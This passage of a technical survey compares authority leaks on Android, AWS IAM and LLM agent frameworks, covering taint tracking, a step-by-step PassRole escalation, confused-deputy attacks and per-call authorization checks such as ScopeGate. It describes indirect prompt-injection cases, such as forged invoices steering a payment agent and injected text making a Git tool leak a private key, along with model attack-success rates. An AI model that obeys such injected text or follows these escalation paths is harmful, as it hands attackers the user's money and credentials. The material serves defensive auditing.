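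Detecting leaks through longer chains of apps remained an unsolved problem. Suppose app C can make phone calls and offers this service only to apps that hold a new permission that C defines. App B holds that permission but lets app A use the service through B. Woodpecker covered only permissions that Android defined, so it could not detect the leak from C through B to A.

### Reducing the called app's rights

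Felt, Wang and colleagues proposed a general repair, IPC Inspection (IPC stands for inter-process communication). When one app sends a request to another, the operating system reduces the receiver's permissions to those that both apps have:

`new rights of receiver = rights of receiver ∩ rights of sender`

If an app with camera and internet permissions receives a request from an app with internet and location permissions, the receiving app can use only the internet while handling the request. The rule also applies to chains of requests, because each receiver passes on its reduced permissions. The researchers' modified version of Android normally starts a new copy of the receiving app for such a request, so the copy that the user has open keeps its permissions.

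A prototype stopped all the attacks that the researchers had found, but the rule would also affect legitimate apps. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner app to read labels. Under the rule, Beer Cloud would have needed its own camera permission. Of 20 randomly chosen apps, 11 were designed to offer or use such services and might have needed changes.

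Under IPC Inspection, an app keeps its permissions when it receives a reply. Otherwise, Beer Cloud would lose its location permission after receiving a reply from the scanner, which lacked that permission, and could no longer search for nearby bars. Felt and colleagues accepted that a malicious reply might trick the app that requested it, but considered this uncommon.

This exception is a serious gap for agents because indirect prompt injections often arrive in tool results. In the invoice assistant, the orchestrator does not have the `pay` tool, so a request from it would remove `pay` from the finance subagent, and the assistant could not pay even genuine invoices. If the company gave the orchestrator `pay` as well, genuine payments would work, but so would the attack, because the outsider's email reaches the orchestrator through replies, which do not reduce anyone's rights. If replies did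 reduce rights, reading one email from a stranger would remove every right that the stranger lacks. The system therefore has to distinguish a payment that the company wants from one that an email requested, in addition to comparing the rights of sender and receiver.

### Following data through apps

Permission re-delegation concerns who can trigger an action. Other tools use *taint tracking* to follow private data. They mark data at a *source*, such as the function that returns the phone's serial number, and check whether the mark reaches a *sink*, such as the function that sends a text message.

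*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) tracked data while apps ran on a modified version of Android. Of 30 popular apps, 20 potentially misused private information, and the 2014 journal version reports a similar fraction from a second test in 2012. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14 percent in the original measurements. This kind of *dynamic* tracking detects only flows that occur during the test run. TaintDroid also tracks copies of data but not how the data influences an app's decisions. If an app checks whether a secret digit is 7 and then sends a 7 of its own, TaintDroid does not detect the leak.

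*Static* tools examine code without running it. They can find flows that no test has triggered, but they may also report flows that can't occur. The best known is FlowDroid, by Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues. *FlowDroid* (2014) criticizes earlier Android tools for coarse approximations that could cause many missed leaks and false alarms. The tool follows data only within single components. Others, including IccTA, DidFail and DIALDroid, try to connect flows across components and apps.

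In *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018) retested six static tools on small apps with known leaks and on 30 large real apps. The comparison is not fully independent, because Bodden co-wrote FlowDroid, which did well. But he also co-wrote IccTA, which did badly on flows between apps.

The comparison scores accuracy with the F-measure, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported leaks that are real with the share of real leaks that the tool reports. The table shows this score for small test cases with flows between apps, then results for the large apps.

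| Tool | Score for flows between apps | Large apps analyzed, of 30 | Confirmed leaks found, of 22 | False leaks reported, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amandroid | 0.429 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| DIALDroid | 0.625 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| DidFail | 0.308 | 27 | 21 | 4 |
| DroidSafe | 0.167 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FlowDroid | 0 | 18 | 22 | 0 |
| IccTA | 0 | 18 | 6 | 0 |

DIALDroid had the best score for flows between apps, but it fell short of the 0.91 its developers had reported on the same cases. FlowDroid scored zero because it was not designed to follow such flows. IccTA's developers had promised this feature, but it failed because IccTA could not connect a result that one component returns with the component that receives it. On an older version of the main benchmark, the tools scored 9 to 25 percent below their published results. Pauck and colleagues could reproduce only one accuracy promise, FlowDroid's, on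 a small set of test cases.

The results for large apps need more caution. The six tools reported 1,007 possible leaks, but more than one tool reported only 26 of these. The researchers checked those 26 by hand and confirmed 22. FlowDroid found all 22, but they come from a small and unusual selection, and nobody checked the other 981 reports. The tools' disagreement may be the more important finding, since auditors who each ran a different tool would have received very different lists.

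### What carries over to agents

An app whose manifest looked harmless could send text messages through another app. Permission lists are even less informative for agents because they omit outsiders, such as a job candidate who hides text in a CV. Many agent tools also have no manifest for Android-style checks to enforce. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that MCP servers often run directly on a user's machine with little isolation.

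The connections between components also deserve attention in agent systems. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare confused deputies among agents with those on Android. They also describe Android apps that deliberately pool their permissions. For example, an app that can read mail credentials and another that can use the internet can together send the credentials to an attacker. The quick screen that flagged 37 percent of Android apps is less useful for agents. Many agents both read outside content and have a sensitive tool, so the screen would flag most of them.

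Lists of functions, sources and sinks go out of date for both Android apps and agents. Stowaway's list described Android 2.2, and phone makers added their own functions. By 2018, four of the six tools that Pauck and colleagues tested could not properly analyze apps built for a recent Android version. The tools' lists also differed; for example, only some included writing to a log as a sink. An agent's list can change whenever the agent connects to a new MCP server, so an auditor should generate the list from the current tool registry before each audit.

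### Where the comparison fails

An Android app's code usually determines which functions it can call, whereas an agent chooses its calls at run time, and the code around the model only limits which tools are available.

The closest Android equivalent to a language model's tool call is *reflection*, which lets a program call a function by a name that it assembles while running. Static tools handled reflection poorly, and every tool call that a model proposes presents a similar problem. Stowaway could not resolve some reflective calls in 105 of its 900 apps. It flagged 53 percent of those apps, compared with 33 percent of the rest, and Felt, Chin and colleagues suspected that false alarms explained part of the difference. In the 2018 comparison, no tool scored above 0.333 on the test cases for reflection.

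Woodpecker could discard thousands of paths because their conditions contradicted each other in the code. This pruning has no direct counterpart inside a language model, which has no such conditions to inspect, but it can still work on the ordinary code around the model.

Test results are also less conclusive for agents. The 15 vulnerabilities in Android's own apps were present on every Android 2.2 phone, and a working test attack was enough to confirm a path. An agent's behavior varies between runs, so a failed attack doesn't rule out a path, though a successful one still proves that it exists.

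Android's permissions gave researchers a fixed policy to test against. If an app without the text-message permission could send texts unnoticed, researchers could report a leak without knowing what the user was trying to do. For agents, Ji and colleagues count any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation, but they acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance.

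## What cloud permission analysis found

An Android app normally acts under its own identity, but on a cloud platform people and programs can also borrow other identities, each with different rights. An auditor therefore has to work out which identities each person or program can take on before working out what they can do. Researchers have done this in detail for Amazon Web Services (AWS), using graph searches and logical solvers. In July 2026, a security company extended its graph search to Microsoft's agents.

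### How AWS decides a request

AWS calls anything that can make a request a *principal*. Principals include users and *roles*, which are identities that trusted users or services can assume. A program that assumes a role receives short-lived credentials with that role's permissions.

Permissions come from policies, which consist of statements that allow or deny actions on resources. AWS refuses a request unless a statement allows it and none denies it. An *identity policy* belongs to a user or role and lists what it may do. A *resource policy* belongs to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and lists who may use it. Each role also has a *trust policy*, which lists who may assume it. Administrators can add ceilings, such as a *permissions boundary* on one role or a service control policy on a whole organization. A ceiling only limits what other policies grant.

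The rules for combining these documents differ between services. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a free tool for mapping AWS permissions, explains several of them. Either the identity policy or the bucket policy can grant a role access to a bucket in the same account, but both must grant it if the bucket is in a different account. Assuming a role in another account likewise takes both an identity policy and a trust policy. For an encryption key, an identity policy can grant access only if the key's own policy gives the account that authority. An auditor who reads one document at a time can easily miss access that exists or report access that doesn't.

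### From launching a server to administrator access

SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) lists several rights that amount to administrator access without looking like it, including the rights to attach a policy and to create an access key for another user. The right to pass a role, `iam:PassRole`, is a less obvious example.

Many AWS services need a role to do their work. For example, a virtual server that reads files from a bucket needs a role that is allowed to read them. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* explains that whoever sets up the server chooses its role, and that AWS then checks whether this person is allowed to pass that role to the server. The PassRole permission exists because the server often needs rights that its developer lacks.

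Suppose a developer named Dana may launch virtual servers on EC2, the AWS service that rents them out, and may pass any role in the account. She can't read customer files or create users. The account also contains a role called `admin`, which an engineer once set up for a maintenance server. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogs the path that is now open to her:

1. Dana asks EC2 to launch a server, selects `admin` as its role, and supplies a startup script.
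2. AWS checks that Dana may launch servers and may pass `admin`. Both checks succeed.
3. The trust policy of `admin` allows EC2 to assume the role, so the new server can obtain temporary credentials for it.
4. The startup script collects the credentials and sends them to Dana.
5. Dana uses them to read the customer files, or to make herself a permanent administrator.

Every check worked as designed. In the Datalog notation used earlier for the invoice assistant, the path depends on a rule with several joint preconditions:

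```
can_become(P, R) :- may_launch(P, ec2), may_pass(P, R),
                    trusts(R, ec2), has_instance_profile(R),
                    same_account(P, R).
```

(An instance profile is the wrapper through which EC2 gives a role to a server.) The rule adds one edge to the graph, `dana → admin`, so Dana can reach everything that `admin` can. If the company limits her PassRole permission to the roles her own applications need, `may_pass(dana, admin)` is false and the edge disappears. AWS recommends this limit and warns against granting PassRole over all roles.

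The same pattern works with many services that run code. Datadog's catalog includes a version that uses the code interpreter AWS offers for agents. A coding agent using Dana's credentials would also have her path to `admin`, even if no one intended it to administer the account.

A limit on a role's maximum permissions can block an escalation path without an explicit denial. SpecterOps gives the example of a deployment role whose identity policy allows it to pass any role and to create functions on Lambda, a service for running short programs. That policy alone would permit an escalation, but the role also has a permissions boundary that lists the Lambda actions and omits PassRole. Only actions allowed by both documents take effect, so the escalation edge doesn't exist, and a tool that read only identity policies would raise a false alarm.

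### A deputy with many customers

Dana misuses a right she holds herself. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes an attacker who has no rights in the victim's account and acts through a company that has some.

A business hires Example Corp to monitor its AWS spending. It creates a role in its own account, writes a trust policy that lets Example Corp assume the role, and gives Example Corp the role's full name. Example Corp has the same arrangement with many other customers.

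1. An attacker becomes a customer of Example Corp.
2. When Example Corp asks which role to use, the attacker supplies the name of the business's role. Role names aren't secret, and the attacker may have guessed it.
3. Example Corp assumes the role. AWS allows this because the trust policy lists Example Corp.
4. Example Corp carries out the attacker's request in the business's account.

Hardy's compiler had the same problem with the billing file. The request named a resource but not the person the deputy was acting for.

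The remedy is an *external ID*. Example Corp assigns a unique value to each customer, say 12345 to the business and 67890 to the attacker, and includes it whenever it assumes a role for that customer. The business adds a condition to its trust policy that requires 12345. If the attacker again supplies the business's role name, Example Corp sends 67890 and AWS denies the request. Example Corp has to choose the values itself, because a customer who could choose their own could copy another customer's.

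This repair works as long as ordinary code selects the ID from the customer's account. If Example Corp instead let a language model fill in the ID from its context, an injected message could change both the ID and the role name. The ID also does not protect against someone who takes over the deputy. In a demonstration network that SpecterOps built with deliberate faults, an attacker who controls a server in a development account can read a stored external ID and use it to enter the next account.

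AWS's own services can be deputies too. CloudTrail, which logs account activity, can write to a bucket in another account. If the bucket's policy lets CloudTrail write without conditions, any AWS customer who knows the bucket's name can have CloudTrail write there. AWS services therefore include the account they are acting for in each request, and AWS recommends that bucket policies check it.

### Searching for chains of rights

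PMapper, an open-source tool by Erik Steringer, draws an account's users and roles, called principals, as nodes and adds an edge wherever one can gain access to another. *Principal Mapper (PMapper)* explains that each query checks a principal and then every other principal it can gain access to. The tool marks principals as administrators if they can effectively perform any operation on any resource, and looks for others that can reach them. Fennerr's *Principal Mapper* gives the example of a user who is not allowed to read a file but can launch a server that is.

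The search is simple, but knowing all the ways to create an edge is hard, and AWS adds more with each new service. As of December 2025, Datadog Security Labs had documented 65 escalation techniques, 27 of which (42 percent) were not detected by any of the open-source tools it evaluated. Some of these 27 are small variations on known techniques, such as deploying resources through a "stack set" instead of a "stack".

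haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* reports that individual tools covered between 7 and 93 percent of the techniques tested, but 44 percent of those techniques came from the catalog of one of the tools, cloud-audit. The high end of the range is therefore a poor guide to how well a scanner would detect techniques its developers had not listed. The figures also reflect only missed techniques, not false alarms.

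False alarms arise when a principal has a permission that an attack needs but the rest of the attack is impossible. Suppose a user may replace the code of any Lambda function. The user gains new rights only if a function exists, it runs under a role with rights the user lacks, and someone invokes it. Datadog Security Labs lists such prerequisites for every technique. It also released more than 100 deliberately vulnerable environments where testers can carry out the attacks (*Pathfinding Labs*, 2026).

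To reduce false alarms, AWSHound evaluates the policies before it draws an edge. It produces data for BloodHound, a program that finds attack paths through identity systems. The path search follows only 36 of AWSHound's 156 kinds of edge. For example, one kind records that a role's trust policy lists a user. The search ignores this edge because a user in another account also needs an identity policy that allows assuming the role. The search does follow a separate edge showing that both policies allow it. In one organization with over 500 accounts, the tool produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in roughly 15 minutes of processing.

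Some conditions depend on facts that don't exist until someone makes a request, such as the request's source network address. For these conditions, AWSHound assumes the answer that favors the attacker and keeps the edge, so a path in the graph is a candidate that someone still has to test.

An empty result from any authority graph rules out only paths made of edges that the tool can draw from the data it collected. For example, AWSHound does not collect the contents of Lambda environment variables, which Datadog notes often contain credentials. An attacker who finds a password there can take a step that is missing from the graph.

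### Checking every possible request

A logical solver takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Amazon's Zelkova uses solvers to analyze access policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes how Zelkova turns a policy into a formula about a request's principal *p*, action *a* and resource *r*. The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows.

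Their example concerns a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. With the action "read" left out because it is the same throughout, the formulas are:

```
X = (p = students ∧ r = Exam.pdf)
    ∨ (p = assistants ∧ (r = Exam.pdf ∨ r = Answer.pdf))

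Y = (r is in the course folder)
    ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = Answer.pdf)
```

Zelkova can check whether Y allows everything that X allows by searching for a request that X allows and Y denies. No such request exists, so Y does. The reverse check fails because Y also lets a stranger read the class roster. Y makes the folder public, and an administrator who tested it only with student accounts might never notice.

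A security rule can also be written as a policy. To require that all reads come from the university's network, the administrator writes a policy that allows only those reads, and Zelkova checks that the real policy never allows more.

This method catches faults that are hard to see in a policy's text. In another example, anyone can send messages to a queue whose policy seems to allow only one source, because the policy uses a form of the condition that also holds when a request includes no source. Zelkova correctly classifies the queue as open to the world.

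Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million real questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it can't handle part of a policy or the solver runs out of time.

Zelkova was built to analyze single policies, and combining its separate results can miss access that AWS allows. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace in account 111 that requests a file from a bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy grants access to account 111 but does not mention Ace. If Ace's identity policy also allows the read, AWS permits it, because account 111 has passed its access on to Ace. Zelkova, given only the bucket's policy and Ace's name, finds no permission. An auditor who required each policy to grant access on its own would wrongly conclude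 that Ace can't read the file.

Their newer analyzer therefore checks the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111, and combines the results with Ace's identity policy. The researchers compared it with AWS's authorization software on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the two agreed every time. The tests also revealed two cases that AWS's public documentation had not fully covered. All the researchers work for Amazon, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison in full because the authorization software is closed-source.

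Customers can use this kind of analysis through IAM Access Analyzer, which reports resources that someone outside a chosen account or organization could access, whether or not anyone has done so. Customers don't have to write a formula, because the method in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* summarizes each policy as a short list of who has access. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the tool errs toward false alarms rather than missed findings when its analysis is inconclusive. But it does not report access by AWS's own services, so it would not report the bucket that trusts CloudTrail unconditionally.

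In June 2025, AWS (2025) added findings about which users and roles inside an organization can access selected storage buckets and databases. These findings are based on several kinds of policy together, but they are unavailable to organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

A solver's "no" covers every possible request, which no amount of testing can achieve. It is only as good as the question, however. If an auditor asks whether Dana's policies let her read the customer files, the correct answer is no, and she can still launch a server as `admin` and read them. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, an Amazon paper, argues that preventing escalation takes both an analysis of relationships between services and precise reasoning about policies. For an agent system, an auditor could use a solver to decide whether each edge exists and a graph search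 to find the chains. (Solvers can also check an agent's individual calls, as the section on run-time checks explains.)

### Permissions that nobody uses

Unused permissions give an attacker more edges to work with, and cloud customers have many of them. The most recent broad figure with a reasonably clear basis comes from Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which reported that 1 percent of granted permissions were used. For workload identities, which belong to programs and virtual machines instead of people, it reported that less than 5 percent were used. Microsoft sold software for managing permissions, so it had a commercial interest in showing a large gap between permissions granted and permissions used.

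An earlier Microsoft report (2021), based on risk assessments at more than 150 organizations, found that over 90 percent of identities used less than 5 percent of their permissions. Organizations that undergo such assessments may not be typical. Sonrai Security, another vendor, gives a somewhat smaller gap in the title of its undated article, *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*. The article attributes the excess to developers who grant broad rights at deployment, before anyone knows what a program will need, and rarely remove them later.

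The exact percentages deserve little weight, because a single wildcard such as `s3:*` grants every action on the storage service. If a program needs only two of those actions, all the others count as unused. The reports consistently find that programs are granted more permissions than they use, but all of the reports come from companies with a commercial interest in that finding.

The *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) from Tenable, which sells cloud security products, found that in 18 percent of organizations, AWS's AI services could assume roles with seriously excessive permissions. Such a role satisfies the trust condition in Dana's path, with an AI service in place of EC2, but an attacker would still need a way to make the service use the role.

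Usage records can also mislead an auditor about the most dangerous rights. AWS creates no log entry for PassRole because it is a permission and not an operation, so someone who searched the log only for PassRole would conclude that nobody uses it. The auditor has to find the event that created the server or function and check which role it received. Removing unused permissions does not close every leak, since the invoice assistant used every permission it held and still had three leaks.

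### BloodHound's extension to Microsoft's agents

On July 28, 2026, SpecterOps extended the commercial edition of BloodHound to agents on Microsoft's platforms. In *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, Shamir (2026) starts by observing that an agent often acts under a different identity from that of the person who invokes it.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent can connect to other services with the credentials of the employee who made it. Suppose the maker has access to sensitive files on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and a colleague without that access may use the agent. BloodHound can draw this path:

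`colleague → agent → maker's identity → sensitive files`

The middle step is an "acts as" edge, called `AZAgent_ActsAs` in the product. The colleague is allowed to use the agent, and the maker set up the connection on purpose and needs the files for work. Azure receives the maker's credentials, which don't show that the colleague prompted the request. A colleague who is also allowed to edit the agent has more influence, because they can rewrite its instructions or change its tools while the maker's credentials stay in place.

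If the agent requires no sign-in, anyone with the link can start the same path. Shamir calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge. One team may have approved public access while another approved use of the maker's credentials, without either team seeing that the two were combined. Microsoft now lets administrators restrict both settings.

In longer chains, the identity in use can change more than once. An agent can start a workflow in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation service, which can start another workflow that uses its own stored connections. The original user's rights may then have no effect on the final access decision. Agents can also have their own identities, which Microsoft groups under *blueprints*. A blueprint can control many agent identities, and someone who compromises it may be able to sign in as each of them. The extension connects a blueprint to its agent identities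 and their permissions in Azure, so an auditor can see what an attacker could reach by compromising it.

The "acts as" edge can overstate what a caller can do. If the agent's only tool reads one calendar, a colleague can't use the agent to delete the maker's servers, even though the maker has permission to delete them. An auditor should check which tools the caller can use through the agent before assuming that the caller can use all of the maker's permissions.

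Microsoft's platforms do not expose every relevant setting to outside software, and SpecterOps leaves out relationships it can't confirm. BloodHound draws the "acts as" edge only after confirming that the agent does not use the caller's identity. It does not yet draw edges for shared connections or for people who may run a workflow but not edit it. Coverage of agents in Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft platform, is in development.

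This choice spares auditors from investigating paths that don't exist, but the graph can also omit real ones. An agent with unreadable credential settings looks the same in the graph as an agent that safely uses its caller's identity. AWSHound, from the same company, instead keeps the edge when it can't evaluate a condition. That approach is safer for a search that must not miss leaks, provided that the graph marks uncertain edges so that auditors can check the confirmed ones first. Shamir reports no counts of missed paths or false alarms, so the size of either problem in practice is still unknown.

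The extension also starts from people who can invoke, edit or own an agent, and does not model the strangers who write the emails and documents the agent reads. In the invoice assistant, the outsider only sends an email, so an auditor would have to manually add the edges from the outsider to the inbox and from the inbox to the reader.

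## Leaks at a single tool call

The paths on Android and AWS mostly ran through several programs, but an agent can leak authority in one call. Suppose a company's accounts agent has one tool, `pay(account, amount)`, and one task, paying suppliers. The agent needs the tool, so an auditor who compares its permissions with its task finds nothing to remove. Then a stranger emails an invoice in a supplier's name but with the stranger's own account number. The agent copies that number into a call to `pay`, and the company pays the stranger.

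### Exposure, form and authorization

Software can check three things before it runs a proposed call: whether the agent has the tool (*exposure*), whether the arguments have the right type and format (*form*), and whether policy allows this call with these exact values (*per-call authorization*). The table applies these checks to four calls that the accounts agent might propose.

| Proposed call | Exposed? | Well formed? | Allowed? |
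|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_user("dana")` | no | | |
| `pay("ACME-001", "lots")` | yes | no | |
| `pay("THIEF-999", 400)` | yes | yes | no |
| `pay("ACME-001", 400)` | yes | yes | only if the company owes ACME 400 |

The agent's tool list determines the first column, and the tool's argument schema determines the second. The last column depends on facts that neither contains, such as who the suppliers are and what the company owes them.

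Surapani and colleagues add two limits around the same call. Software can check whether the current step needs the tool, and it can trim the output before the model receives it. For example, an agent that looks up a customer's delivery address does not need to also receive the customer's payment details.

### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three general frameworks for building agents (LlamaIndex, LangChain, and LangChain's companion LangGraph) and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for code that compares a call's argument values with a policy before the tool runs and blocks the call if the comparison fails or crashes.

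Simplified, the general frameworks handle a proposed call like this:

```
call = parse(model_output)             # tool name and arguments
tool = tools_by_name.get(call.name)    # exposure
if tool is None:
    return "tool not found"            # goes back to the model
args = check_shape(tool, call.args)    # form, in common cases
return tool.run(args)                  # the effect
```

By default, no code between the last two lines checks the call against a policy. LangChain's callbacks let developers observe a call, but developers can't rely on them to block it. In LlamaIndex, a request for a tool that doesn't exist returns an error message to the model but raises no security alert, so an operator may never learn that an injected instruction prompted the request.

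A list of permitted actions and the scope of its Stripe key limit what the Stripe toolkit can do. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, the key's owner chooses "None", "Read" or "Write" for each kind of resource. These settings control which actions and resources the model can reach, but they do not specify amounts or recipients. Within them, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency, customer or redirect address the model supplied. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may apply further checks.

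To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built two real LangChain tools, `update_payout_account` and `issue_refund`, on top of a simulated merchant system. The test used fixed text in place of a compromised model's output, with a proposal to change the payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's normal dispatch made the change. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

Because the output was fixed, the demonstration shows what the framework does with a bad call but not how often a model proposes one. A separate test of 27 models measured that, using injected requests that presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the action 60 percent of the time on average, and flagship models 19 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The rates depend on one researcher's choice of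 attacks, but they are high enough that a developer can't count on the model to refuse.

### A check outside the model

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a control called ScopeGate, ordinary code that runs between the model and its tools. The operator writes the policy, and no model output may enter it at any stage. ScopeGate tests each proposed call in this order:

1. *Scope*: it denies the call if the policy does not list the tool.
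2. *Authorization*: it denies the call if a restricted argument, such as the account, has a value outside the approved list.
3. *Money ceiling*: it denies a payment or refund unless the amount is an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
4. *Idempotency*: for tools with lasting effects, the policy can require an idempotency key, a value that lets a service recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate denies the call if trusted software has not supplied one.
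5. *Default deny*: it allows only calls that pass every stage, and treats any error as a denial.

Given the same payout proposal, ScopeGate denied it at the second stage, because the approved list contained only the merchant's own account.

Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 fixed attacks, including lookalike letters, invisible characters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. The current version of ScopeGate allowed none of them. An earlier version had allowed a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because a test such as `NaN > ceiling` is false and the code therefore did not detect an excess. In a second test, a language model acted as the attacker and received ScopeGate's reason after each denial. Over 40 rounds it made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which failed. The other rounds produced nine malformed outputs and two legitimate calls, which ScopeGate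 allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten benign calls.

The tests are small, and ScopeGate's own author designed them. If the 29 attempts had been independent random samples, a bypass rate of up to about 10 percent would still fit the result at 95 percent confidence. That figure is a rough guide, because a fixed check returns the same answer whenever it receives the same call and policy. The more important uncertainty is whether some untried kind of call would get through. The tests show that the code enforces its policy against several dozen plausible tricks, and the NaN bug shows why such tests are worth running.

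The ten benign calls provide little evidence about wrongful denials. Under the same assumption, they are consistent with a rate as high as 26 percent. An approved list with one account is also unusually easy to maintain. A company that adds suppliers every week would have to update its list before paying each new one, and people under time pressure may approve new entries carelessly. Surapani and colleagues argue that evaluations of such controls should measure wrongful denials, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks stopped.

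Some leaks would pass ScopeGate even if its code had no bugs. The published algorithm checks only the arguments that the policy restricts, so an operator who restricts the account but forgets the redirect address lets the model choose that address. The algorithm checks each amount against the ceiling but keeps no running total. It also can't detect a payment to the wrong approved supplier, since every value in that call is on the list.

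### Whose job the check is

The usual reply is that this check is the responsibility of the integrator, the developer who builds an application on the framework. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to limit permissions to what the application needs and to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way they permit. If a database login allows deletion, the developer should expect the model to delete data. *Agentic application risks*, from the language-model interface Open WebUI, likewise treats many such failures as inherent in autonomous agents rather than as defects in an application's code. Mellafe Zuvic reports no vulnerability in the three products and describes their defaults as documented design choices.

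The reply is partly right. A framework's developers can't know which accounts a merchant has verified, so someone else has to write the policy. But the developers could still make the framework refuse to run any tool that moves money unless it has a policy. Read-only logins don't help when an agent has to make payments.

Frameworks increasingly let developers add the check. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes how Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, raises an event before each tool call so that the integrator's code can block the call. LangChain offers optional software that pauses calls to chosen tools for human approval. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, a developer can now add a rule that inspects the arguments and pauses only some calls. Calls that the rule does not select run without review, and so do calls to tools that the developer forgot to list. The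 rule runs again when the agent resumes, and if it returns a different result, the tool can run even though the reviewer rejected the call.

Integrators who have to implement per-call authorization themselves produce many separate versions of it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 27.2 percent of engineering teams had abandoned their framework's authorization and written their own fixed rules. An auditor should therefore assume that an application has no per-call authorization until someone points to the code that performs it.

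Stripe's remote server has more protection than the toolkit code in the audit. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* marks refunds and money transfers as needing human confirmation and advises users to turn on tool approval in their own software. From December 2026, the server also rejects full-access keys and accepts only keys created for agents or a user's sign-in. A single tool, `stripe_api_write`, handles a long list of operations. Creating a refund is marked as needing confirmation, but canceling a subscription and voiding an invoice are not. An auditor can tell almost nothing about a call's effect from the tool's name, and so has to treat the requested operation as an argument that also needs authorization.

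Human confirmation works as per-call authorization only if the person can recognize a wrong value. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes a refund agent that always pauses for human approval and shows the reviewer a language model's assessment. An injected message that influences the agent might also influence the assessment, so the reviewer should check the recipient and amount against the company's own records.

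### What a tool's code can do

A tool can also do more than its arguments request or its description suggests, because an MCP server on a user's computer often runs with all of that user's permissions.

In 2025, Li and colleagues collected 2,562 servers from the directory MCP Market and searched their source code for functions that could use those rights. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56 percent), functions that run other programs or control the system in 1,237 (48 percent), file functions in 613 (24 percent), and low-level memory functions in 25 (1 percent). One server, a blog publisher, ran Git commands built from unchecked input, so an attacker could use the input to add other commands.

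The counts measure what the code contains, not how much of it is excessive, since a web search tool needs network access and a file editor needs file access. An auditor can therefore use the study to decide where to look, but not to estimate how many servers leak.

Its conclusion about popularity is also doubtful. Li and colleagues write that less popular servers contain riskier code, because servers with at most ten GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. But the totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so they appear to count servers rather than calls. For file and system functions, the shares within each group show the opposite pattern. File functions appear in 20 percent of the least popular servers and 62 percent of those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars, and system functions appear in 45 and 91 percent. This may be because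 popular projects contain more code.

### Tools that read beyond their stated scope

A later study tested whether attackers could use this surplus access. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, examined tools that can reach files their description and setup do not justify. They call the fault *filesystem capability laundering*, again using "capability" for a permission. In their notation, a tool *t* has the fault when

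`Reach(t) ⊄ B(t)`

where `Reach(t)` is everything that attacker-influenced arguments can make the tool read or write, and `B(t)` is what its stated purpose and its setup justify.

Their main example is `git_add` in Anthropic's Git server, which marks files for inclusion in the next saved version of a project:

1. Injected text leads the agent to call `git_add` with a path that climbs out of the project folder to the user's private login key.
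2. The user's software asks for approval of a routine Git operation, and the user agrees.
3. The server passes the path to a library, which copies the key's contents into the project's Git database without checking where the file is.
4. The agent asks for the pending changes, and the server returns the key as text.

The fault is in `git_add`, which read a file outside the project, although disclosing the file takes a second call. The tool's developers fixed the fault by making `git_add` use Git's own command-line program, which rejects paths outside the project. Leaks from combining tools are also discussed under static audits.

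To find more cases, the researchers built MCP-FSD. A language model first reads each server's source code and reports places where a file path supplied by the caller reaches a file operation without an adequate check. Four filters then select candidates for testing. They prioritize findings that belong to a callable tool, check for an argument that can carry a path, check whether the tool's reply could plausibly contain file contents, and require that the server run locally.

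For each remaining candidate, MCP-FSD estimates the tool's proper boundary from its description, argument schema, launch settings and code. For `git_add`, this is write access to the project folder and read access to the software it depends on. The system plants a fake credential outside the boundary and a harmless file inside, then runs three cases:

| Case | Request | Sandbox enforcing the boundary | Required result |
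|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fake credential | off | the reply contains the credential |
| 2 | harmless file | on | the tool works normally |
| 3 | fake credential | on | the reply does not contain the credential |

The first case shows that the attack works. The other two show that the boundary stops it without breaking the legitimate request, so the three cases together are useful evidence of both the leak and the repair.

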